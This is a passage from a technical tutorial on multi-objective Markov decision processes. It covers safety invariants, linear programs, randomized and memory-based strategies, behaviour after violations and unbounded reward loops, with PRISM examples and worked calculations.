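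Without discounting, the model has to change before the linear program can work, for two reasons. First, whether a run keeps an invariant depends on the whole run, but the rows of the program add up rewards for single actions. Second, a machine that stays off forever is in the same state infinitely often, so some of the expected counts are infinite. Etessami and colleagues point out that discounted models avoid the second problem because discounted counts are always finite.

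We add to the example the invariant that the machine never jams. Every failed attempt jams the machine. A jam is an unsafe state, and from it the machine goes straight back to the same job.

The first change is to record violations, because the state alone doesn't show whether a machine at the first job has already jammed. A two-state automaton starts in "kept", moves to "broken" at the first jam and stays there. In the product of the MDP and the automaton, each state is a pair, such as (first job, kept) or (first job, broken). For an invariant, this at most doubles the number of states. More complicated temporal conditions need larger automata, but the construction is the same.

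The second change adds actions to the end components, the parts of the model where a run can stay forever. If the record in an end component is "kept" and no action there earns any reward, we give each of its states an action that means "stay here forever". A run that stays there never breaks the invariant, so the action leads to a new final state and gives an artificial reward of 1, which counts only towards the invariant. In end components where the record is "broken", we add a similar action that gives a reward of 0.

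With several conditions, the action can pay towards each of them separately. For the machine with an off switch, the payments are:

| Where the machine stays forever | Paid towards "never jams" | Paid towards "both jobs finished" |
|---|---|---|
| off before finishing, no jam | 1 | 0 |
| off before finishing, after a jam | 0 | 0 |
| finished, no jam | 1 | 1 |
| finished, after a jam | 0 | 1 |

A run takes the extra action only once, so the expected reward for "never jams" equals the probability that the machine never jams. The safety probability can therefore be treated as an expected total reward, and its threshold becomes a linear constraint like the one for energy. The extra action also removes the infinite counts, because it replaces the endless stay.

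A run can be credited with keeping the invariant only once it commits to staying in the end component, because a machine at the second job may have avoided a jam so far but could still jam on its next attempt. The end component must have zero reward, because the extra action cuts off any reward the agent would have collected there later. Models where a rewarded loop can go on forever need separate treatment.

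For the machine without an off switch, let f1, s1, f2 and s2 now count only attempts before any jam, and let F1, S1, F2 and S2 count attempts after one. The variables k and b are the expected numbers of times the machine takes the extra action with the record "kept" and "broken". The rows for the invariant, with a threshold of 0.95, are:

```
first job, kept:       f1 + s1 = 1
second job, kept:      f2 + s2 = 0.9 f1 + s1
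finished, kept:        k = 0.9 f2 + s2
first job, broken:     F1 + S1 = 0.1 f1 + 0.1 F1
second job, broken:    F2 + S2 = 0.1 f2 + 0.9 F1 + S1 + 0.1 F2
finished, broken:      b = 0.9 F2 + S2
invariant:             k >= 0.95
```

Adding the six flow equations gives k + b = 1, so every run ends in exactly one of the two ways. Combining the first three gives the safety probability, k = 1 − 0.1 (f1 + f2), so a threshold of 0.95 allows an average of at most 0.5 fast attempts before the first jam. Fast attempts after a jam do not appear in the formula because the invariant is already broken by then.

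The actual machine does not have the extra action. When the program's solution uses it, the machine instead switches to a strategy that keeps it in the end component, which here means staying finished.

### One coin at the start

The strategy with probability 5/6 may toss a coin several times at the first job. Another strategy reaches the same expected time and energy with a single toss at the start. With probability 9/11, the machine follows "fast, slow", attempting the first job fast until it succeeds and then doing the second slowly. With probability 2/11, it follows "slow, slow".

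Under "fast, slow", the first job takes 10/9 attempts on average. The expected time is 10/9 + 3 = 37/9 and the expected energy is 200/9 + 10 = 290/9. "Slow, slow" takes 6 units of time and 20 units of energy. The averages are

time: 9/11 × 37/9 + 2/11 × 6 = 37/11 + 12/11 = 49/11,

energy: 9/11 × 290/9 + 2/11 × 20 = 290/11 + 40/11 = 30.

The probability is 9/11 rather than 5/6 because of retries. When the machine tosses a coin before every attempt, it may choose slow after a failed fast attempt. It chooses fast in 5/6 of the attempts, but fast completes the first job in only 0.9 × 10/11 = 9/11 of the runs.

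Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give a general formula for this conversion in discounted models. The weight of an action is its probability at each visit divided by the expected number of visits to the state if the agent always took that action there, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The formula also works for the machine, where the values before scaling are (5/6) / (10/9) = 3/4 for fast and (1/6) / 1 = 1/6 for slow. They add up to 11/12, so the weight of fast is (3/4) / (11/12) = 9/11.

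In game theory, a behavioural strategy randomizes at each step, while a mixed strategy picks a deterministic strategy at random at the start. According to Kuhn's theorem, which Main and Randour (2025) discuss in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, each kind can reproduce the other exactly in an MDP, but the copy can be complicated. To copy the strategy with probability 5/6 by a single draw, the machine would have to draw the number of fast attempts it will make before switching to slow, which can be arbitrarily large. For a strategy that tosses a coin at every step forever, the draw has to range over uncountably many deterministic strategies.

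The copy need not be exact if only the expected values matter. Main and Randour prove that whenever all expected payoffs are finite, some mixture of finitely many deterministic strategies has the same expected values as the original strategy, and two such strategies are enough for the machine.

The two strategies can still produce different runs. With one toss at the start, the machine never tries the first job fast and then slow, but with a toss before each attempt it sometimes does. The expected number of jams is 1/11 in both cases, but the probability of no jam is 11/12, or about 0.9167, with a toss before each attempt, and 9/11 × 0.9 + 2/11 = 101/110, or about 0.9182, with one toss. With one toss, the jams are slightly more concentrated because a machine that jams once will try fast again. A designer who cares about the invariant therefore can't treat the two strategies as interchangeable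 just because they agree on time and energy. The linear program for the product model distinguishes them because it counts attempts before and after a jam separately.

### Why the best strategy mixes

Mixing two of the courier's routes gives the points on the straight line between them. The same is true of any two strategies, however much memory they use, if a coin toss at the start decides which one to follow. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The linear program's solutions also form a convex set, because the constraints are linear and the average of two solutions satisfies all of them.

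Optimizing a single weighted sum of the objectives never requires randomization, though. A weighted sum of rewards is one reward, and a single reward always has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and memoryless (on the product model, if there is an invariant). Each vertex of the front is the best point for some weighted sum, so a deterministic strategy reaches it.

Etessami and colleagues use this fact to show that the linear program covers every achievable combination of probabilities of reaching several sets of final states. The program's solutions correspond to memoryless strategies, which may be randomized, and the points that these strategies achieve form a convex set. Suppose a strategy with memory reached a point outside this set. A straight line would then separate the point from the set, so for some choice of weights the point would have a higher weighted sum than any memoryless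 strategy achieves. But for any choice of weights, some memoryless strategy does at least as well as every other strategy, so no such point exists. Forejt and colleagues extend the result to expected total rewards.

A threshold usually falls inside an edge of the front rather than at a vertex. The machine's front is a single edge from "slow, slow" (energy 20, time 6) to "fast, fast" (energy 400/9 ≈ 44.4, time 20/9 ≈ 2.2). Along this edge, each extra unit of energy saves 1.7/11 ≈ 0.155 units of time.

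| Deterministic strategy | Expected fast attempts | Expected time | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| one fast attempt at the first job, slow afterwards | 1 | 4.3 | 31 |
| fast, slow | 1.11 | 4.11 | 32.2 |
| fast, fast | 2.22 | 2.22 | 44.4 |

The optimum at a threshold of 30 requires an average of 10/11 fast attempts, which no deterministic strategy can achieve, even with memory. A deterministic strategy that starts with a fast attempt makes at least one in every run. One that starts with a slow attempt moves on to the second job, where it either makes a fast attempt in every run or finishes without any. The expected number of fast attempts is therefore either 0, with an expected energy of 20, or at least 1, with an expected energy of at least 31. Only "slow, slow" meets the threshold of 30, and its expected time is 6, which randomizing reduces to 4.45.

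Randomization would not be necessary at a threshold of 31, because one fast attempt followed by slow ones meets it exactly. It is also unnecessary at 20, where Forejt and colleagues report a minimum time of 6. Above 44.4, extra energy doesn't help because the machine already makes every attempt fast.

Forejt and colleagues also plot the minimum time against the energy threshold for higher failure probabilities. At a threshold of 30, the same equations give about 4.83 for a failure probability of 0.2, 5.15 for 0.3 and 5.43 for 0.4. As failures become more likely, each fast attempt saves less time on average, and the threshold allows fewer of them. At a failure probability of 2/3, a fast job would need three attempts on average and take as long as a slow one.

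In Main and Randour's example, a commuter wants to arrive within 40 units of time as often as possible and keep the average journey short. The commuter can cycle or try to take the train, which a strike often delays. No deterministic strategy gives both a probability above 0.9 of arriving on time and an expected journey below 27. The commuter can achieve both by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to keep trying the train or to try it twice before cycling. Main and Randour conclude that in many multi-objective problems, randomization is useful only for balancing the objectives.

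### How many random choices are enough

An optimal strategy may have to randomize, but only in a few states. If a linear program with non-negative variables has an optimal solution, it has one with at most as many non-zero variables as rows. The machine's program has three rows, two for flow and one for energy. Each of the two states needs at least one action with a non-zero count, which leaves room for at most one extra action, so the machine needs to randomize in at most one state.

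The same count works in general. If the strategy can reach n states and there are K thresholds, there are n + K relevant rows, and each state needs at least one non-zero variable. Some optimal strategy therefore uses at most K more actions than a deterministic memoryless strategy and randomizes in at most K states, however many states the model has.

Not every optimal strategy fits this description. The machine could also divide its fast attempts equally between the jobs, with f1 = f2 = 5/11. It would then choose fast with probability 10/23 on every attempt at either job. The expected time would still be 49/11, but the machine would randomize in two states for no benefit.

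The bound is a classical result about constrained MDPs, proved for several ways of adding up rewards. Ross proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that K constraints never require randomization in more than K states. His result covers long-run averages in finite models where every deterministic memoryless strategy leads to a single recurrent class, a set of states that the run keeps revisiting. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends it to models with countably many states. For discounted rewards, Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that K extra actions are enough.

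A matching bound applies to tossing a coin at the start. Denardo and colleagues show for discounted models that K constraints require a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic memoryless strategies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. The machine's "fast, slow" and "slow, slow" fit this description because they differ only at the first job. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* presents a separate linear program for finding the best such mixture.

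Main and Randour give a more general bound of d + 1 strategies for d objectives. One optimized objective and K thresholds make d = K + 1 objectives, so their bound is K + 2 strategies. It is larger because it covers every achievable combination of values. On the front, one fewer strategy is enough, so two objectives require a mixture of only two strategies.

The bound means that even a large model can have an almost entirely deterministic strategy. Forejt and colleagues used their method to design a power manager for an IBM disk drive. In one experiment, they minimized power consumption while limiting the expected queue size and the expected number of lost requests. By the counting argument, these two limits require randomization in at most two states of the product model.

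Feinberg and Shwartz note that a memoryless strategy with only a few randomized states may still randomize infinitely often in a single run, because it can keep returning to the same state. They describe other optimal strategies in which the number of constraints also limits the amount of randomization along each run, but these strategies need to keep track of time.

When the objectives are long-run averages, a deterministic strategy can sometimes replace a randomized one, because a run that never ends can balance the objectives over time. For a single constraint, Ross shows that a round-robin strategy, which alternates between actions in a fixed pattern, is optimal in his setting. The machine cannot balance its objectives this way because it does its two jobs only once.

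### Before and after the toss

When the courier tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe route and the middle one, the expected reward is 5.5 and the safety probability before the toss is 0.95. After the toss, the safety probability is 1 on the safe route and 0.9 on the middle one. Half of the trips therefore start with a collision risk of 10%, twice what the threshold seems to permit.

Both numbers are correct. The query uses the one from before the toss, which is the right one for a designer who wants to limit collisions over many trips. If the courier tosses the coin before each of 1,000 trips, there will be about 50 collisions, all on the 500 or so trips by the middle route. Which trips they happen on doesn't matter to a company that sets its insurance budget by the total number of collisions.

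For this to work, the company has to toss the coin separately for each trip. If it tosses once for the whole year and sends every trip by the same route, it will have either no collisions or about 100. The average is still 50, but a budget that covers 60 collisions would be too small half the time.

The safety probability after the toss matters if someone has to accept the risk of a particular trip. A passenger who learns that today's route is the middle one faces a risk of 10%. It also matters to a regulator who limits the risk of every trip once the route is known. Under such a limit, each route in the mixture must have a safety probability of at least 0.95 on its own. The best choice is then detour, with a reward of 5, which is 0.5 less than when the threshold applies before the toss.

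The courier must also accept the first toss for the threshold to hold. Suppose the coin selects the safe route, with its reward of 4. If the courier runs the query again, the answer is still to toss a coin, for an expected reward of 5.5, so a second toss looks better than setting off. A courier who tosses again every time the safe route comes up will always end up on the middle route, with a safety probability of 0.9, even though each toss on its own is optimal for the query.

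The energy threshold of the two-job machine works in the same way. With one toss at the start, the expected energy afterwards is either 290/9 ≈ 32.2 or 20. With a toss before each attempt, it is 32 if the first toss selects fast and 20 if it selects slow. Only the average before the toss is 30. That is enough if the threshold is an electricity budget for thousands of runs. If it is the capacity of a battery, an expected value is the wrong quantity to limit, even without randomization. A run of "fast, slow" uses 30 units without a failure and 50 with one. About 8% of runs exceed 30 under either randomized strategy.

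A safety probability can also change during a run without a coin toss. If the digging machine digs twice and then rests, its safety probability is 0.81 at the start and 0.9 once it has survived the first dig. That change comes from the environment, and no strategy can make a dig safe. But the courier's coin is the designer's choice, so a designer who needs the threshold to hold after the toss can remove the coin and accept the lower reward.

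## An invariant broken by accident: why the strategy needs memory

A run can also break its invariant through bad luck and then carry on. Take a robot that must never leave its marked lane. On the way to a junction it slips out of the lane with probability 0.2, whatever it does, and steers back in. It then reaches the same junction as a robot that did not slip, and makes one turn there. A careful turn earns 2 and has no risk. A reckless turn earns 10 and takes the robot out of the lane with probability 0.5. The example is constructed, and in PRISM it looks like this:

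```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..4] init 0;  // 0 = start, 1 = slipped, 2 = junction,
                      // 3 = out of lane after the turn, 4 = finished
  [go]        s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=1);
  [recover]   s=1 -> (s'=2);
  [careful]   s=2 -> (s'=4);
  [reckless]  s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=4) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [recover]   s=3 -> (s'=4);
  [stop]      s=4 -> true;
endmodule

label "inlane" = s!=1 & s!=3;
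label "cleanturn" = s!=3;

rewards "task"
  [careful]   true : 2;
  [reckless]  true : 10;
endrewards

rewards "violations"
  [recover]   true : 1;
endrewards
```

The invariant is `G "inlane"`. A robot that always turns carefully keeps it unless it slips, so its safety probability is 0.8. A robot that always turns recklessly must also avoid leaving its lane at the junction, which has probability 0.5, so its safety probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A robot can also turn carefully if it has stayed in its lane and recklessly if it has slipped, which gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

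| Strategy | Expected reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| always careful | 2 | 0.8 |
| careful unless it has slipped | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| always reckless | 10 | 0.4 |

"Careful unless it has slipped" dominates "always careful". It earns 1.6 more at the same safety probability, because it takes risks only in runs that have already broken the invariant.

### One remembered bit

At the junction, `s` is 2 whether or not the robot has slipped, so a memoryless strategy has to treat both cases alike. It can only turn recklessly with some fixed probability p, which gives an expected reward of 2 + 8p and a safety probability of 0.8 − 0.4p. An expected reward of 3.6 requires p = 0.2, which lowers the safety probability to 0.72. Randomization does not make up for the missing memory here, because some of the reckless turns happen in runs that were still safe.

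With memory, the front is the line from (3.6, 0.8) to (10, 0.4). Without it, the best points lie on the line from (2, 0.8) to (10, 0.4). At a required safety probability of 0.6, the best expected reward is 6.8 with memory and 6 without. At 0.4 the two rewards are equal, because the robot turns recklessly in every run and so memory does not help.

One bit of memory, recording whether the robot has slipped, is enough. A step counter would work just as well in this model, because a robot that slips reaches the junction one step later.

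Memory helps here because runs with and without a violation later reach the same state. The courier's model keeps them apart because a collision leads to a separate state. The proof by Etessami and colleagues that memoryless strategies suffice for several targets likewise assumes that a run stays in a target once it gets there, but the robot's slip breaks that assumption.

The 2012 method of Forejt and colleagues adds the bit automatically by pairing each state with the set of targets that the run has already reached. This set serves the same purpose as the two-state automaton used for the linear program. The robot's only target is the set of states outside the lane, so the junction becomes two states, one paired with the empty set and one with the set that contains this target. When a run leaves a target state for the first time, the target joins the set and the run collects a one-off reward,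 which is −1 if the query puts an upper limit on the probability of reaching the target. A strategy that depends only on the current pair is memoryless in this product, but in the original model it needs the bit. With n targets, the product can have up to 2ⁿ copies of each state, and the strategy needs up to n bits.

Control engineers call a threshold on the probability that a whole run stays safe a joint chance constraint, and they add the same bit to the state, as in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024). In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues prove that for tasks with a fixed number of steps, an optimal strategy needs only this bit and one random choice at the start between two deterministic strategies, which may also depend on the time step.

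Discounting can be another reason the strategy needs memory. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out that the best strategy may change over time if the cost is discounted and the safety constraint is not. This is because the same cost counts for less later in the run, while a violation counts equally at any time.

### Conduct after a violation

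Suppose the designer uses a weighted sum, reward + w × safety probability. If the robot reaches the junction without a slip, a careful turn scores 2 + w and a reckless one 10 + 0.5w, so careful is better whenever w is above 16. After a slip, the safety probability of the run is 0 whatever the robot does. The scores are then 2 and 10, so the robot turns recklessly however large w is.

Giving safety strict priority doesn't help either, because after a slip both turns are equally good for safety and the reward breaks the tie. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) proves that, in games where an opponent also moves, optimal strategies under a strict ranking need to track only which objectives the run has already satisfied or violated.

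A fishery that Schmid and colleagues simulated in 2023 shows this effect. The manager wants the largest catch over 100 time steps, and the fish stock must stay at or above 13 units throughout with probability at least 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops, so under the optimal strategy the manager tries to catch whatever remains when the stock is at high risk. In another example, a vehicle should stay out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. If it enters by accident, it keeps going through the area whenever that is the most efficient route. The best strategy after a violation does not depend on the weight, so the program can compute it once and reuse it for every weight.

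A low threshold can also lead an agent to break the constraint on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. The agent can either give up, which has cost 0 and always violates the constraint, or try, which has cost 1 and satisfies it with probability 0.5. If the required safety probability is 0.25, the strategy with the lowest expected cost chooses each option with probability 0.5, so the agent gives up in half of its runs before anything has gone wrong.

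Their simulated delivery robot does the same on a larger scale. It has to reach a target safely with probability 0.6 while using as little actuation as possible. In an environment with a narrow gap between obstacles, average actuation is 16.23 in successful runs and 0.68 in failed runs, because the robot stays near the start in most of the failed runs. Lowering the required probability does not reduce actuation in the successful runs, and only increases the number of runs in which the robot stays near the start.

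The 2023 paper calls such strategies "controversial" for many applications. It considers the objective suited to tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters once broken. I think a designer can easily miss the problem, because the safety probability on the front is correct and the reckless turns do not lower it.

### Changing the objective

A designer who cares about what happens after the first violation has to include that in the query. The next table gives the robot's values under several objectives. The row "reckless one time in five" shows the memoryless strategy with p = 0.2.

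| Strategy | Safety probability | Reward until the first violation | Expected violations | Probability of a clean turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always careful | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| careful unless it has slipped | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| reckless one time in five | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| always reckless | 0.4 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the reward ends at the violation, a robot that has slipped gains nothing by being reckless. "Careful unless it has slipped" and "always careful" then have the same values, so memory brings no advantage. After a slip, careful and reckless turns both earn 0, so a solver may return either one. This doesn't matter if the designer can switch the robot off after a slip. Otherwise, the designer should ask for a memoryless strategy or add a rule for breaking ties. The new reward also leaves out anything the robot earns after a slip. A robot that always turns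 carefully and keeps working after a slip still earns 2 on average, but the new reward counts only 1.6.

Schmid and colleagues (2026) propose a related change, minimizing the cost of safe runs only. They argue that nobody cares how much battery a crashed quadcopter used, or how much fuel an airline saved on a flight that crashed. When a violation is reversible, as when an office is a few degrees too warm, the savings are real and the usual objective makes more sense. With the narrow gap, the change cut the average cost of successful runs from 16.23 to 14.31. The average cost of failed runs rose to 6.75 because the robot was now trying to get through.

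If the cost of unsafe runs is not counted, an agent whose run is accumulating a high cost could make it unsafe on purpose to avoid that cost. Schmid and colleagues prevent this by also excluding safe runs above a certain cost from both the cost and the safety constraint, so the agent gains nothing by making a high-cost run unsafe. But the agent then has to remember its accumulated cost, which takes far more than one bit. The program divided the cost into 225 levels and needed a copy of its 50 × 50 grid of positions for each. The incentive to make a run unsafe does not arise when maximizing a non-negative reward, because the agent would lose the reward from that run.

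**Counting violations.** The designer can replace the safety probability by the expected number of violations:

```
multi(R{"task"}max=? [ C<=4 ], R{"violations"}min=? [ C<=4 ])
```

As in the courier example, the time limit lets PRISM combine a reward to maximize with one to minimize, and every run finishes within that limit.

The pairs of reward and expected violations are (2, 0.2), (3.6, 0.3) and (10, 0.7), which lie on one line. Each reckless turn adds 8 to the reward and 0.5 to the expected violations, whether or not the robot has slipped before. Memory therefore no longer helps, and turning recklessly one time in five gives the same pair as turning recklessly after every slip. Memory doesn't help with any other finite expected totals either, because they depend only on the expected number of times each action is taken.

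The two strategies with 0.3 expected violations distribute them differently across runs. Under "careful unless it has slipped", 20% of runs have at least one violation and 10% have two. Under "reckless one time in five", 28% have at least one and 2% have two. The expected number of violations is the better measure if each departure from the lane endangers a different passer-by, while the safety probability is better if the first departure does nearly all the damage.

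The probability of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations, so limiting the expected count to 0.3 guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.7. This guarantee can be very conservative. In a second vehicle example from the 2023 paper, which required a safety probability of only 0.1, planning with the expected count and using it as the bound gave a cost of 4,113. Planning with the count but computing the true safety probability reduced the cost to 3,330, and optimizing with the safety probability itself reduced it to 1,522.

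The definition of a violation also matters. The robot's model counts each departure from the lane, but the method in that comparison counts every time step in an unsafe state. Schmid and colleagues show that counting steps can favor the less safe strategy. One strategy becomes unsafe at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe. Another becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so if the two strategies do equally well on the other objective, the method selects the one that is twice as likely to fail, however heavily the designer weights safety.

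Counting steps changes behavior after a violation. The vehicle leaves the restricted area as fast as it can, and its average cost rises from 7,260 to 7,580 at the same safety probability of 0.9. In the fishery, the manager protects the stock for most of the period but deliberately crashes it near the end, when few steps remain to be counted. The catch is 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 under the safety-probability criterion.

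**Adding an objective for later conduct.** The designer can keep the safety probability and put a separate threshold on what happens at the junction:

```
multi(R{"task"}max=? [ C ], P>=0.8 [ G "inlane" ], P>=0.95 [ G "cleanturn" ])
```

"Careful unless it has slipped" fails this query because its probability of a clean turn is only 0.9. The answer is 2.8.

How much the threshold of 0.95 restricts the robot after a slip depends on the probability of a slip. The threshold allows a bad turn in 5% of all runs, which is a quarter of the runs with a slip. If the robot slipped with probability 0.01, it could turn recklessly after every slip and still make a bad turn in only 0.5% of runs, so the threshold would have no effect on what it does then. The threshold therefore has to be stricter when slips are rarer.

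### When a strategy needs both memory and a coin

To earn 2.8, the robot must remember whether it has slipped. If it has not, it turns carefully, because any reckless turn would push the safety probability below 0.8. If it has, it tosses a fair coin to choose between a careful and a reckless turn, because turning recklessly after every slip would violate the threshold on clean turns. A strategy without memory or without randomization can earn at most 2.

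Etessami and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which the model has no random transitions. A state labelled P1 has two actions. Action a returns the run to P1, while action b leads to a state labelled P2, where the run stays forever. The goal is to find a strategy under which the run has a positive probability of visiting P1 infinitely often and a positive probability of visiting P2 infinitely often.

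A deterministic strategy produces a single run, which either takes b at some point or never does, so one of the two probabilities is 0. A memoryless randomized strategy also fails, because if it takes b with positive probability at each visit, it eventually takes b with probability 1, and the run visits P1 only finitely often. The solution is to toss a fair coin on the first visit to P1 and, if the result is a, to choose a on every later visit. Each label then has probability 1/2. The agent has to remember that it has already tossed the coin, whereas the robot has to remember that an accident has happened.

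Neither example needs more than one bit of memory. More complicated conditions can need more, but Etessami and colleagues show that if any strategy satisfies a query about the probabilities of temporal-logic conditions, some randomized strategy with finite memory does too. The amount of memory it needs depends on the model and the query.

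## A loop that earns reward forever: when a tiny risk buys unlimited reward

The robot that has slipped out of its lane can gain only 8 by turning recklessly, because it makes one turn and stops. The gain has no limit if breaking the invariant leads to a loop in which the agent collects reward forever. In their 2011 paper, Forejt and colleagues use a model with three states to show what this does to a multi-objective query. From the start, the agent moves either to a state where it keeps the invariant and earns nothing, or to one where it breaks the invariant and earns 1 at every later step. In PRISM, with names added, the model looks like this:

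```
mdp

module loop
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 = start, 1 = invariant broken, 2 = invariant kept

  [enter]  s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [avoid]  s=0 -> (s'=2);
  [earn]   s=1 -> true;
  [idle]   s=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "safe" = s!=1;

rewards "pay"
  [earn]  true : 1;
endrewards
```

Suppose the agent enters the loop with probability q, so that its safety probability is 1 − q. A run in the loop has an infinite total reward, so the expected total reward is infinite for every q above 0, even one in a billion. At q = 0 it is 0. Consider this query:

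```
multi(R{"pay"}>=1000000 [ C ], P>=0.999999 [ G "safe" ])
```

By the definition of achievability, the answer is true for any reward threshold and any safety threshold below 1. At a safety threshold of exactly 1, no reward above 0 is achievable. The query is well posed, but its answer is useless for choosing a strategy, because a risk of one in a billion and a risk of one half both give infinite expected reward. The expected value also doesn't describe a typical run, since almost every run earns 0 when q is one in a billion.

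The Pareto front is even more misleading, because it contains only the point (0, 1). Any achievable pair with a safety probability below 1 is dominated by a pair with the same safety probability and more reward. A designer who saw this front would conclude that the agent cannot earn any reward.

A small change to a model can create such a loop. The digging machine from the first section earns at most 20 on average because it eventually breaks and stays broken. If we add a repair action that returns the broken machine to intact, it can dig and be repaired forever. Choosing once at random, with probability q of digging forever and otherwise resting, then gives an infinite expected reward and a safety probability of 1 − q.

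### The finiteness condition

Forejt and colleagues exclude these cases with a condition on the query. If a reward has no time limit and the query either maximizes it or bounds it from below, its expected total must have a finite upper limit over all strategies that meet the query's probability thresholds.

The condition therefore depends on the thresholds as well as the model. It holds with `P>=1 [ G "safe" ]`, which excludes every strategy that might enter the loop, but fails with a threshold of 0.999999. It also fails for a Pareto query, which has no probability thresholds to exclude any strategy.

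A reward with an upper limit doesn't need this condition. If each step in the loop used 1 unit of fuel and the designer limited the expected fuel, any strategy that entered the loop with positive probability would break the limit. The query would then have an ordinary answer.

To check the condition, the program looks for a rewarded action inside an end component, a part of the model where a run can stay forever. The expected reward is unbounded exactly when some strategy meets the probability thresholds and has a positive probability of taking such an action. This is an achievability query about probabilities alone. For the loop it is:

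```
multi(P>0 [ F s=1 ], P>=0.999 [ G "safe" ])
```

The answer is true, so the expected reward is unbounded. If the threshold is 1 instead of 0.999, the answer is false and the original query can go ahead.

The proof that the check is correct starts with a strategy that meets the thresholds and takes the rewarded action with positive probability. Forejt and colleagues change the strategy so that when the agent reaches this action, it stays in the end component for many more steps and then continues as if the detour had never happened. They work in the product model, which records whether the invariant is broken, and the detour cannot change that record. The probabilities therefore stay the same, while the expected reward grows without limit as the detour gets longer. The proof also applies to a loop of safe states that earns infinite reward at no risk, so a query that maximizes this reward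 fails the condition even with a safety threshold of 1.

If the query passes, the program removes the rewarded actions in end components, since no strategy that meets the thresholds can use them. It then removes states with no actions left and actions that could lead to removed states, and repeats this until nothing changes. With a threshold of 1, it removes `earn` first, then the broken state, then `enter`, so the agent can only avoid the loop and earn 0. Skipping this step would give a wrong answer, because the count for `earn` appears on both sides of the flow equation for its state in the linear program and cancels out. The count could then be arbitrarily large even if the agent never entered the loop.

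PRISM's manual lists finite rewards as an assumption of its multi-objective queries, and PRISM's methods can't return a valid result for a query that violates it. Value iteration computes the best total for one step, then two steps, and so on until the values stop changing. The loop adds the same amount each round, so without a check the computation would never finish. Quatmann and Katoen's *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* describes a procedure built on Storm that generalizes the approach of Forejt and colleagues. Storm also needs finite values for maximized total rewards. In either program, the designer has to change the model or the query.

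An ordinary query for one reward is a useful first test because it can return infinity. If `R{"pay"}max=? [ C ]` is finite, the reward is finite under every strategy, so the condition holds for any thresholds. If it is infinite, the condition may still hold because the thresholds can rule out the strategies that make the reward infinite.

### Maximizing one total while minimizing another

Even with finite rewards, PRISM cannot maximize one total and minimize another without a time limit, as in the courier example. The 2012 method of Forejt and colleagues requires non-negative rewards in the model and minimizes a reward by negating it. A weighted sum could then mix positive and negative rewards, and value iteration can compute such sums incorrectly.

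In a constructed example, an agent can take a job that earns a fee of 10, but it must then pay a bill of 4. It can also wait first, at no cost, for as long as it likes. If fee and bill have equal weight, the best total is 10 − 4 = 6. But the best total within n steps is 10 for every n, because the agent can wait and take the job at the last step, so that the bill never counts. The values settle at 10 immediately. From the second round on, waiting looks better than taking the job, because its computed value is 10 rather than 6. The program would therefore choose to wait forever, which earns 0.

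Storm can combine the two kinds of total. It first finds each part of the model where the agent can stay without any reward or cost, and merges that part into a single state. In that state, the agent must choose between leaving and staying for good. In the example, the agent can no longer put off the decision, and the computation gives 6.

A time limit helps in PRISM because the best total within n steps is then exactly what the designer asked for.

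### Limiting the number of steps

A time limit also makes the reward from the loop finite. With a limit of k steps, the agent uses the first step to enter the loop and earns 1 in each of the other k − 1. Its expected reward is q(k − 1). For k = 1,001, the query is:

```
multi(R{"pay"}max=? [ C<=1001 ], P>=0.999 [ G "safe" ])
```

The threshold allows q = 0.001, so the expected reward is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. With k = 100,001, the same risk gives an expected reward of 100. PRISM's linear programming method does not support time limits, so these queries need value iteration.

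The front is now the line

expected reward = (k − 1) × (1 − safety probability),

and the exchange rate between reward and safety is k − 1. The designer sets this rate by choosing k, even if the choice was only meant to make the computation possible.

How a longer horizon affects the agent's behavior depends on the objective. If the designer requires an expected reward of at least 1 and maximizes safety, the best safety probability is 1 − 1/(k − 1), which is 0.99 for k = 101, 0.999 for k = 1,001 and 0.99999 for k = 100,001. A longer horizon makes the agent safer because the agent needs to enter the loop less often. If the designer instead maximizes reward + 1,000 × safety probability, entering the loop scores k − 1 and avoiding it scores 1,000, so the agent never breaks the invariant at k = 1,000 and always breaks it at k = 1,002.

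The horizon can also change which strategies are on the front. Suppose the agent has a third option, a job that earns 5 immediately and breaks the invariant with probability 0.01. At k = 101, entering the loop with probability 0.01 earns 1, so the job is a vertex of the front. At k = 1,001, entering the loop with the same probability earns 10, so the job is no longer on the front. The change happens at k = 501, where both earn 5.

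A front with a time limit should therefore always come with the value of k, and ideally with a second front computed for twice that value. For the digging machine without repair, going from 100 to 200 steps raises the highest expected reward by less than 0.001, because the machine has almost certainly broken by step 100. For the loop, the same change raises the highest expected reward from 99 to 199. If the reward grows in proportion to k, the front mainly reflects the designer's choice of k.

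### Discounting and averaging

Discounting by γ makes the reward finite too. The agent enters the loop at step 0 and earns 1 at every step after that, so its expected reward is

q × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = qγ / (1 − γ).

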